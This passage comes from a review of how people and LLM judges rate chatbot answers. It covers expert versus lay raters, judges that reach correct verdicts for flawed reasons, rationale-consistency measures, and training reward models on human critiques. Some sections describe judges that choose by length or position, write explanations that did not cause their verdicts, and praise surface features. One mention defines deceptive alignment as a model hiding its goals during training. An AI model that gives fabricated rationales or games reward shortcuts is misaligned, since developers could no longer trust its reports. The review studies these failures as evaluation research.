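*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* reports a similar result. On a fairly open-ended problem, experts selected fewer but more revealing pieces of information than novices. The experts' judgments were also more accurate and closer to one another. *The Effects of Expertise and Information Relevance on Information Search Strategy* (Lebsack, 2001) found that experts searched through less information than novices when some of it was irrelevant. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* cites research showing that people can decide more accurately by ignoring some cues, for instance when many of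 them overlap.

A pharmacist's whole rationale might be "B misses the interaction." A minimum word count, or an audit that rewards detail, would favor a patient's paragraph on tone, layout and length over this. Projects that use such checks should probably set them separately for experts.

Counts of how many factors someone uses can also mislead. In a 1978 experiment by Phelps and Shanteau, livestock judges appeared to use fewer cues in a realistic set of cases than in an artificial one. But the realistic set had 16 cases and the artificial one 128, so a cue needed a much larger effect in the realistic set to be statistically significant. Many cues were more strongly related to the judgments in the realistic set. An analyst who fits weights to 20 labels from a pharmacist and 400 from a crowd worker could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the pharmacist considers fewer factors.

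A professional title doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgment exists but emerges only under certain conditions. Bonner (1990) found that knowledge of the task helped experienced auditors choose and weigh evidence in one auditing task but not in another. A project can test its experts on a few items with known answers before relying on them.

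Experts may also be unable to explain how they make their judgments. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of one factor on their ratings often depended on the level of another. A rule like that is hard to state in a sentence, and someone who tries will probably simplify it. Slovic also mentions a physician whose stated reason was "Because it looks like it!" That answer wouldn't help train a model, but it may have been more honest than an elaborate one.

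### Criteria from experts, users and models

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared what experts, lay users and language models require of a good answer. They recruited five dietitians, five math teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person wrote criteria for answers to three chatbot requests, such as one for advice about a breakfast cereal. They first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then read answers from three models and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models went through the same two steps.

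For the cereal request, one dietitian asked for cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fiber and protein. A lay user wanted to see all the ingredients and nutrition facts. One model's criterion called for a detailed assessment of the added sugar but set no limit.

The table shows how many criteria of several kinds the average person or model wrote, before and after seeing the answers.

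| Subject of the criteria | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet safety | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions (nutrition) | 2.6, then 0.6 | none, then 0.4 | none |
| Being understandable (nutrition) | none, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Layout (nutrition) | none, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
| Layout (math) | none, then 1.8 | 1.0, then 1.6 | none, then 0.8 |

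Experts and lay users differ more clearly on content than on presentation. No lay user wrote a criterion about diet safety, either before or after seeing answers. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts concentrate on facts and lay users on presentation, which fits the criteria written before seeing answers, when no expert mentioned layout. But after reading some answers, the dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria about being understandable as the lay users did. Experts seem to care about presentation too, but to think of it only when they read a badly written answer.

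People and models also drew different criteria from the answers. People often added criteria because something was wrong or missing. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. The models mostly turned the content of the answers into requirements, which sometimes contradicted the experts. One model required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could continue, but a model required the hint to lay out the next steps.

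After reading the answers, all three groups started asking for things the answers already contained, such as bulleted lists. This makes it hard to tell whether reading an answer helped someone work out what they want or whether they just copied what they saw. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any answers and, if the budget allows, bringing them back afterwards to look for faults. Lay users can contribute after reading answers, during ordinary usability tests. Models can draft basic checks from the request alone.

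This is sensible advice, but nobody has tested whether the staged process makes scores more reliable. Each group had only five members per field, so one dietitian who said much more than the others could noticeably change an average. The models date from 2024 and received short, simple instructions. Newer models with better instructions would probably write more specific criteria.

### Where experts and automated judges disagree

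If experts and models judge answers by different criteria, they will probably prefer different answers. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) measured how often they do in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their field, with one answer in each pair from GPT-4o and the other from the older GPT-3.5. They chose the better answer overall, answered two narrower questions about each pair, and explained every choice. GPT-4, acting as the LLM judge, did the same tasks, both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay users per field later chose the better answer overall.

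| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users with the judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The study's best-known figures are 68% and 64%, the rates at which the judge agreed with experts when acting as an expert itself. Experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time, so the judge disagreed with them only somewhat more often than they disagreed among themselves.

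The figures are also less precise than they look. Every percentage that involves the judge is a multiple of four, which is consistent with 25 questions per field, so telling the judge to act as an expert seems to have changed the result on one question per field. The results on narrower questions are even weaker evidence. On clarity in mental health, agreement with experts fell from 70% to 40% when the judge acted as an expert, but each category had only about ten questions, so the drop reflects about three questions.

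The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Experts objected to advice that could do harm, while the judge often missed the potential harm. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the person a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge tended to repeat details from the question or the answers, while experts brought in outside knowledge.

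Experts and the judge also assessed clarity differently. The judge often treated more detailed answers as clearer, but experts wanted simple language and no more detail than the reader could use. A psychologist preferred a short answer partly because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find a long one worrying. The judge and the experts mostly agreed on tone and on referring people to a professional.

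Szymanski and colleagues suggest that lay users agreed more with the judge because developers tune models on lay people's preferences. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's answers were probably more detailed than GPT-3.5's, and lay users who could not check the content may have chosen by detail, as the judge did. GPT-4 is an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges. But a preference for detail could persist even in a judge with far more knowledge of dietetics, if its training labels came from people who share that preference.

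Experts can welcome a long answer when the added detail is useful. In 2023, Fangyuan Xu and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between long answers to the same question and explain their choices. The experts often cited completeness. No automatic measure then in use predicted their preferences well. The dietitians in the 2024 study also praised thorough answers when the extra material taught the client something, such as why a food was on the list.

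### Expert and lay readers of fiction

Trained readers judge creative writing differently from other readers, even though they have no technical facts, such as drug interactions, to check. Li argues in *Engaging experts and LLMs in corpora development* (2025) that experts can find basic weaknesses in text that most people consider good. One of Li's examples is *Art or Artifice?*, a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which professional writers judged stories by language models and found them much less creative than published ones.

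Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared expert and lay readers in 2025. Readers saw pairs of passages, one by a trained writer and one by a model, both imitating a well-known author. When the model had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained the model on the author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages. The experts did not know which passages came from a model, so they were evidently judging the writing itself.

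Comparisons of expert and lay raters need to hide who wrote each text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial story in 99 ways, and the other from GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were switched. Thirteen language models given the same task chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time. The labels also affected the reasons given, and the same feature could count for or against a passage depending on its supposed author. If experts can guess which text a model wrote and lay readers can't, some of the apparent difference in taste may come from prejudice about the author.

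### Nine experts and a model that imitates them

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, found that experts' stated criteria mostly did not help a model predict their scores. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. They scored six dimensions: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity (whether anyone needs the product), market size, and competitive advantage.

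After the scoring, each expert filled in a questionnaire with three parts. They described their job and experience, explained how they assign scores on each dimension, and scored several example proposals with short reasons. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, give the same scores as each expert. They used four methods:

- The model received only the proposal and a description of the dimension.
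- The prompt also included a few proposals with the expert's scores.
- The researchers fine-tuned the model on the expert's scores, which adjusts its behavior quite broadly.
- They used *model editing*, a small targeted change to the model's weights that researchers normally use to correct single facts. The method was AlphaEdit, which tries to leave the model's other knowledge intact.

The editing experiments compared three kinds of information: the expert's background alone, background plus stated criteria, and background plus criteria and reasoning on examples. The table shows how often the model's score exactly matched the expert's. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from editing with background alone.

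| Expert | Proposal only | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Editing, background | Adding criteria | Adding criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
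| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Average | 16.1% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 29.4% | −3.2 | −5.1 |

Adding stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one, and made no difference for one. Adding the reasoning as well gave the same counts, but accuracy fell more on average.

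Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it. The brokers in Slovic's study are evidence for this, as is the average 11-point gain in accuracy from putting a few scored examples in the prompt. But tacit knowledge explains only why the criteria might not help, not why they would lower accuracy. If a description leaves out most of what an expert does, adding it should make little difference. To lower accuracy, the criteria must either mislead the model or interfere with the editing.

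The researchers also suggest that the criteria could mislead the model if experts made them up afterwards. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, and people often give plausible reasons that were not their real ones. Their standards may also have shifted in the meantime. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. A fair test would compare criteria written before, during and after scoring, but the study has only the last kind. The reasoning on examples should suffer less from this problem, because experts gave it together with the scores it explained, but adding it made the results worse.

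Chance could account for some of the losses. The published percentages fit test sets of roughly 40 to 150 scores per expert. If that is right, the drop from adding criteria is one to three scores for six of the seven experts and eight scores for expert G. If criteria had no effect, seven or more of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time. The choice of how many edits to use may also have added noise. Editing on background averages 29.4% in the table, but no single number of edits averaged more than 25.4% across the experts. The table therefore seems to use a different number of edits for each expert, perhaps whichever worked best. Picking the best of several noisy results can easily produce differences of a few points.

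The editing method is probably the most serious problem. AlphaEdit was designed for short facts, not for a page about how someone weighs market size against originality. Longer text may make the edit less precise, whether or not the text is true. The study reports no results for fine-tuning on the criteria or for the more obvious approach of putting them in the prompt. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model and one editing method. The result will remain better evidence about AlphaEdit than about experts until someone tries the same questionnaires in the prompt of a stronger model.

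Accuracy averaged 33% to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for need validity and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues argue that raters can judge the easier dimensions from the proposal itself, while the harder ones require outside knowledge or values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, and the study elsewhere lists it among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge.

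An accuracy of 4% is also worse than guessing, since random guesses would be right 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point one. A model does that badly only if it keeps giving scores that the experts rarely give, for example by calling almost everything innovative. This is a difference in how strictly the model and the experts use the scale. Subtracting a point or two from every score might fix much of it without the model learning anything about what the experts value.

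Experts matched their own earlier scores 37.5% of the time, so a model can't be expected to match them much more often. Several figures in the table are close to this level or above it. But counting only exact matches makes the model look better than it is, because the experts' repeat scores never differed by more than one point, while about 42% of the edited model's scores were at least two points off. The percentages for the experts are also consistent with as few as eight repeat scores, so they are only a rough guide.

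Expertise written down as principles has helped models in other work. Li describes a 2024 project by Zhan and colleagues in which a model helped people reinterpret upsetting events, such as losing a job. The researchers gave GPT-4 principles based on psychologists' knowledge, such as reconsidering whether the person was really to blame, and psychologists rated the replies. Li concludes that models sometimes benefit more from well-chosen principles than from example answers written by experts. These principles described how to do the task well and did not have to match any one psychologist's habits. Experts can probably state a professional standard more accurately than they can describe how they score.

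### Matching the question to the rater

Experts are worth their cost when the answer depends on knowledge that isn't in the text. In the ibuprofen example, pharmacists should judge whether the advice is correct, leaves out a warning, or could hurt someone. Patients should judge whether they understand the reply, would act on it, or find it patronizing. Asking patients what they understand is more reliable than having an expert guess, and usually cheaper. In the 2024 study, experts received $75 for a survey of 25 comparisons, and lay users about $12 an hour.

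*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that experts have the greatest advantage on moderately structured problems, and the least on problems with very much or very little structure. A careful lay rater can check the maximum dose of ibuprofen against the package, and can also judge which of two safe replies is more pleasant. A pharmacist's time is best used on questions between these extremes, such as whether general advice is safe for someone who hasn't said which blood-pressure tablets they take.

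For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, had trouble designing evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried about putting their knowledge into training data. The team ended up combining expert reviews with the developers' own judgment and scores from an automated judge. In a project like this, it is probably better to ask experts for detailed reasons on a small, well-chosen set of items than for thousands of labels.

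A project that uses both expert and lay raters should keep their labels separate. Suppose ten pharmacists and ten patients compare a correct but dense reply with a clear one that omits a warning. Nine pharmacists prefer the dense reply, and eight patients prefer the clear one. The pooled vote is 11 to 9 for the dense reply, which looks like indifference even though the two groups have strong, opposite preferences. Two randomly chosen pharmacists would agree 80% of the time and two patients 64%, but two people drawn from the pool would agree only 48% of the time. A project that discards contested pairs would therefore discard this one.

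The pooled result also depends on whom the project recruited. With 40 patients instead of ten, voting in the same proportions, the clear reply would win by 33 to 17. Patients are easier to find and cost less than pharmacists, so pooled datasets will tend to follow patients' preferences even on questions of safety. If a project needs a single label for each pair, it can set a rule in advance, such as that a reply can't win if most pharmacists consider it unsafe, however much patients like it.

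## Testing whether an automated judge decides for the reasons people give

Developers usually test an automated judge by counting how often its verdicts match those of human raters. In the ibuprofen example, a judge that chose reply A for its length would pass this test as easily as one that caught the medical error. But LLM judges and generative reward models also write out their reasons, so researchers can compare these with the raters' reasons. Several groups did so in 2026, and all found judges that reached the raters' verdict while missing their reasons.

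### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge that picks at random between two replies is right half the time. Suppose a judge evaluates some pairs correctly on their merits, guesses at random on the rest, and gets 80% of all pairs right. The 20% it got wrong were all guesses, and it probably guessed right on about another 20%, so about a quarter of its correct verdicts were luck. A judge can also beat random guessing by using a shortcut. If raters mostly prefer longer replies, a judge that always picks the longer one will usually agree with them.

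In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts on pairs from HelpSteer3 came with a flawed critique. In one example, two replies explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picks the right reply for its structure and calls both factually correct, but the human critique objects that the other reply gets the history wrong.

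| Judge | Verdicts matching the raters | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Share expected from coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 24% |
| RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.24% | 54% |

The last column applies the coin-flipping calculation to each judge's accuracy and is not from the study. Its values are close enough to the measured shares to suggest that having only two options explains much of the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced flawed critiques noticeably more often than guessing would. It may have relied on shortcuts or raised points that the raters had not written down.

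The same researchers found that, on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, models hardly ever reached the right answer through an invalid solution, because a wrong method seldom happens to produce the right number. Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, so people who train models on mathematics often remove them or rewrite them to ask for the answer itself, but a preference pair can't be rewritten this way.

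In these figures, a "flawed" critique is one that is unlike the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored how much each judge's critique overlapped with the human one, so it also graded its own critiques. To validate the method, the researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. The overlap scores agreed with these labels in 39 to 46 cases, depending on how the researchers calculated overlap. The version that compared only the main points, giving equal weight to missed and extra ones, agreed in 45 cases (92%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97%, and errors of this size could shift the figures in the table by several points.

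The 49 cases are also a good argument for collecting human reasons. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a critique was correct without showing it the human critique, it agreed with the hand labels in only 36 cases. GPT-4o-mini agreed in 13, far fewer than expected from random guessing, presumably because it accepted most critiques that sounded reasonable.

A different definition of "flawed" gives different numbers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3, but had Gemini 3 Pro merge the raters' comments into one reference and then decide whether each critique captured the reference's core reasoning. By this test, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, less than half the earlier figure. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 5.6%, but it had an advantage because it also wrote the references and checked the critiques against them.

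Comparing judges under one definition is therefore more informative than any single percentage. Lai and colleagues tested two open models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that matched the raters' verdicts almost equally often (74.7% and 74.1%). But RRM-32B's reasons were wrong for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

### How rationale consistency works

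A single yes or no for a whole critique doesn't show which reasons the judge missed. Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose work on atomic reasons came up earlier, proposed a finer measure in February 2026. *Rationale consistency* is the share of the human reasons that a judge's own list recovers. They calculate it as follows:

1. GPT-5 turns the raters' comments on a pair into a list of atomic reasons.
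2. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, lists five reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores how well the judge covered each human reason. A full match scores 1, partial matches score 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a vague remark such as "B is better" scores 0.
4. Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human reason, and the pairing that gives the highest total is used.
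5. The total is divided by the number of human reasons, and the results are averaged over all pairs.

In symbols, for $N$ pairs:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

$S_k$ is the total matching score for pair $k$, and $H_k$ is the number of human reasons for it. Suppose the human list for the ibuprofen replies has three reasons: reply B wrongly denies the interaction, never mentions blood pressure, and sounds curt. A judge that explains the false claim gets 1 for the first reason. If it adds that reply A "covers more of the risks", it might get 0.25 for the second, and if it doesn't mention tone, it gets 0 for the third. Its score for the pair is then 1.25 / 3, or about 0.42. A judge that combined all three into one reason, such as "B is wrong, incomplete and rude", could get credit for only one of them.

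A measure like this is called *recall*, because it counts the human reasons the judge found and ignores any extra ones. The limit of five reasons stops a judge from raising its score by listing as many reasons as possible, but it also caps the score at 5/7, or 0.71, on a pair with seven human reasons.

The main test set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 pairs, with 250 each from general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and languages other than English. The lists average 4.4 reasons. Each list merges the comments of several raters, so it may not match what any one of them thought. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults and to ignore statements that contradicted one another, so the lists leave out the points on which the raters disagreed.

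The second set, CW-Atomic, contains the 207 writing samples on which all three raters agreed, including fiction, film reviews and popular science articles. For this set, Gemini 3 Flash merged the raters' points and removed general ones.

### Two judges and an advertisement

The "Tips" advertisements show what the score adds to a verdict. The raters' four reasons were response A's missing name, hashtags and excess length, and response B's failure to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose response B, as the raters had.

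In the reasons that Wang, Liu and colleagues quote, o3-mini listed response B's emoji, clear labels, and "Under 100 Characters" heading as strengths, but gave none of the four human reasons. The larger model gave three of them: the missing name, the length of at least two of response A's advertisements (110 to 120 characters), and response B's omission of the idea of playing in advance. It missed the fourth, which concerned the hashtags.

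The count is correct, since two of the advertisements have 119 and 120 characters with hashtags, but without hashtags all four are under 100. The user wrote only "count limit 100", which could also mean words, and a judge that read it as words would lose credit for a sensible interpretation. o3-mini's reasoning is still flawed, because it relied on response B's own heading.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this kind of failure "deceptive alignment". The term is unfortunate, because in most writing on AI safety it refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide different goals. Here it only means giving the right answer for the wrong reasons, and nothing suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything when it praised the emoji.

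### Scores for 19 models

The researchers tested 19 models and used Qwen3 Plus to match the reasons. The models agreed with the human verdicts roughly 76% to 82% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so accuracy barely distinguishes the models in the middle of the range. Rationale consistency varied much more, from about 0.2 to a little under 0.4. On this measure, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their accuracy was similar.

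The version of the paper published in July 2026 gives exact scores on both test sets for nine of the models:

| Model | HelpSteer3-Atomic | CW-Atomic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.288 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
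| o3-mini | 0.205 | 0.177 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked the measure's reliability in two ways. They first repeated the matching with DeepSeek R1 in place of Qwen3 Plus, and the evaluated models' scores hardly changed ($R^2$ = 0.983, where 1 means that one set of scores perfectly predicts the other). This suggests that the choice of matching model has little effect on the scores, but the two matching models could share the same mistakes, and averages over many pairs can hide errors on single pairs. In one published case, the matching model matched two of GPT-5's reasons to the wrong human reasons but still produced the correct total.

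The second check compared the rankings on the two test sets, which had different raters and different kinds of text. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most of this agreement comes from the weaker models. The same four models lead both columns, but in the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 move ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The measure seems good at telling strong judges from weak ones, but worse at ranking the strong ones. Some of the reordering may also reflect real differences in ability, since a model can be better at judging writing than code.

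These scores are for models released in 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. The closest newer test is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026). Its raters compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and wrote a separate reason for each of five criteria, such as truthfulness and safety. Asking the 12 automated judges for reasons did not consistently bring their verdicts closer to the raters' preferences. The study can't show whether rationale consistency has risen, because its judges were no newer than those in the table, and it used different data and automatic text comparisons instead of matched lists.

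### Valid reasons that earn nothing

A judge gets no credit for a valid reason that is missing from the human list. In one HelpSteer3 pair, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Response A suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers. One of GPT-5's objections was that this overlooked Douglas Hurd, another of her ministers. One of the raters also remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the remark was not on the list because it did not criticize either response.

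GPT-5 still scored 100% on this pair because it also found all three listed reasons. But the objection about Hurd took one of its five places. On a pair with five listed reasons, a judge that uses one place for a valid unlisted point can score at most 80%.

Lai and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, but they argue that it matters less in practice than in theory. If most pairs had several equally good explanations, strong models would often disagree with the reference, yet GPT-5 in its reasoning mode did so in only 11.7% of its correct verdicts. This argument is reasonable, although language models trained on similar text might converge on the same reasons anyway. The 49 hand-labeled critiques also give it some support. If many of them had been valid but unusual, overlap with the human critique would have been a much worse guide to whether a critique was correct.

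Every judge is scored against the same lists, so reasons missing from them should lower all the scores without changing the order much, as long as the judges overlook more than the raters do. But a judge that finds a bug in code that all the raters missed would score lower than one that repeats the raters' complaints, and this will probably happen more often as judges improve. A project could have an expert read a sample of the judges' reasons that aren't on the raters' lists and add the valid ones.

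A score of 0.36 is also hard to judge without knowing what a person would score. Raters who agree on a label often give different types of explanation, as in the sentence-pair datasets, and matching specific points is harder than matching types. HelpSteer3's raters also followed a detailed rulebook, which a judge must infer unless its prompt includes the rules. Scoring a new rater's five reasons against the existing lists would give a realistic target, which might be well below 1.

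In one study, GPT-5 captured the core reasoning behind almost nine in ten of its correct verdicts, but in the other it recovered only 36% of the listed reasons. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and references. The most likely explanation for the low scores is that strong judges usually find the main reason but miss many of the smaller ones. Finding the main reason may be enough for choosing between two replies, but it is less useful to a developer who wants a full list of faults to fix.

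### Whether the stated reasons decided the verdict

A perfect score would show only that a judge can name the faults that people named, and its verdict could still depend on something else. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) points out that LLM judges can write persuasive explanations that cite features that did not cause the decision, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings. An explanation that fits the verdict doesn't rule this out. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that consistently supported their verdicts even when those verdicts contradicted the human raters.

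Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the causes of wrong verdicts inside 64 judges whose internal workings are open to inspection. Judges sometimes favored the worse answer because of its position or length, even though their internal activity contained enough information to identify the better one. In 41 of the judges, the researchers edited this activity while the model was running. The edits could change the verdict, and they helped locate the pathways that carry the position and length biases. The gap between internal information and verdict was not universal, and reading the internal activity gave no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a list of criteria.

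A judge could therefore learn to write the reasons that people give while still choosing by length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests judges by changing a cue unrelated to the texts' quality, leaving the texts themselves unchanged, and checking whether the verdict or the explanation changes. If swapping the order of the ibuprofen replies makes a judge prefer reply B, the drug interaction can't have decided its verdict, however well the judge explained the pharmacology.

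Editing the replies tests a stated reason more directly. A developer could move the false claim about the interaction from reply B to reply A without changing the length or tone of either. A judge that decides by accuracy should then switch to reply B. Showing the edited pair to the human raters would test their stated reasons too.

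## Training automated evaluators on human rationales

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse, because an outcome reward doesn't depend on them. In a February 2026 study, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer3's labels alone. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and on creative writing it fell from 0.24 to 0.17. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers think the model stops looking for evidence because doing so takes effort and hardly raises the reward.

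Training automated evaluators on human rationales can make their examination of responses more useful. Four studies from 2026 tried this with increasingly elaborate methods, all using at least some data from HelpSteer3.

### Imitating human critiques

The simplest method is imitation, in which a developer gives the model a prompt and two responses and trains it to produce a rater's critique and verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others in *EnGRICH*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, on 12,000 critiques from HelpSteer3, then averaged each model's accuracy over seven sets of preference pairs.

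Imitation raised Gemma3-12B's average from 63.10% to 65.20% but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 62.91% to 61.41%. Qwen3-4B's largest drop, from 52% to 46%, was on RewardBench 2, where a judge has to prefer one good response over each of three others.

One likely reason is that a critique records what a rater found but not how they found it. A HelpSteer3 rater could look up a date with a search engine and then write "the date is wrong". A model trained to imitate that sentence learns to claim that dates are wrong without learning to check them. Imitation also gives the filler in a critique as much weight as the one sentence that mattered. In the remaining methods, the model writes its own critiques and is rewarded for the better ones.

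### A bonus for resembling the human critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose January 2026 study counted the flawed critiques behind correct verdicts, call their method RM-NLHF, for "reward modeling from natural language human feedback". It adds a bonus to the ordinary outcome reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda B & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

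$B$ is 1 if the model's critique is similar enough to the human one and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. To measure similarity, GPT-5-mini picks out the core arguments in both critiques, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. It then calculates an *F1 score*, which combines recall (the share of the human arguments that the model found) with precision (the share of the model's arguments that match a human one):

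$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model gets the bonus if F1 is above 0.5. When the human critique names a fatal error, such as reply B's false claim, only that error counts as a human argument. If the model's critique identifies the error and adds one other core argument, it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so the model gets the bonus. If it adds two other core arguments, F1 drops to exactly 0.5 and the model gets no bonus, even if both added arguments are sound.

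In the earlier example, a model wrote four critiques of the ibuprofen pair, three of which picked reply A. Under the outcome reward, each of the three had an advantage of 0.58. Suppose only one of them catches the medical error, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The four rewards become 1.5, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages become 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. Training then pushes much harder toward the critique that caught the error than toward the other two that picked A. The bonus also helps when all four critiques pick reply A, because it still gives the good critique a higher reward than the others.

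A critique with the wrong verdict gets no bonus, however good its reasons are. Wang, Wang and colleagues justify this partly by their finding that wrong verdicts hardly ever came with sound critiques, so any similarity to a human critique in those cases is probably an accident or a mistake by GPT-5-mini. When they tried giving the bonus regardless of the verdict, average accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and late in training the critiques stopped becoming more like the human ones.

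Under this rule, the reward depends heavily on the label. If the raters got a pair wrong, a critique that correctly explains their mistake earns nothing, while one that gives a false justification for their choice earns at least 1. Project teams should therefore check their labels before training on reasons, especially for pairs where a strong judge and the raters disagree.

### Scoring pairs that have no critique

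Most preference data has no human critiques. In the main RM-NLHF experiment, only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs had them. For the others, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an extra model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the model's critique. MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques, where the true reward is known. On a pair without one, a correct verdict earns

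$$R = 1 + \max(0, \hat{R} - 1)$$

where $\hat{R}$ is MetaRM's prediction. A wrong verdict still earns 0.

The judge's style changes as it trains, so MetaRM has to change with it. The researchers tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding the critiques for half of the pairs. Updating MetaRM at every step gave slightly better judges than freezing it at the start (55.5% against 54.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 63.6% against 62.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one). Updating it at every step also worked about as well as using human critiques for all the pairs.

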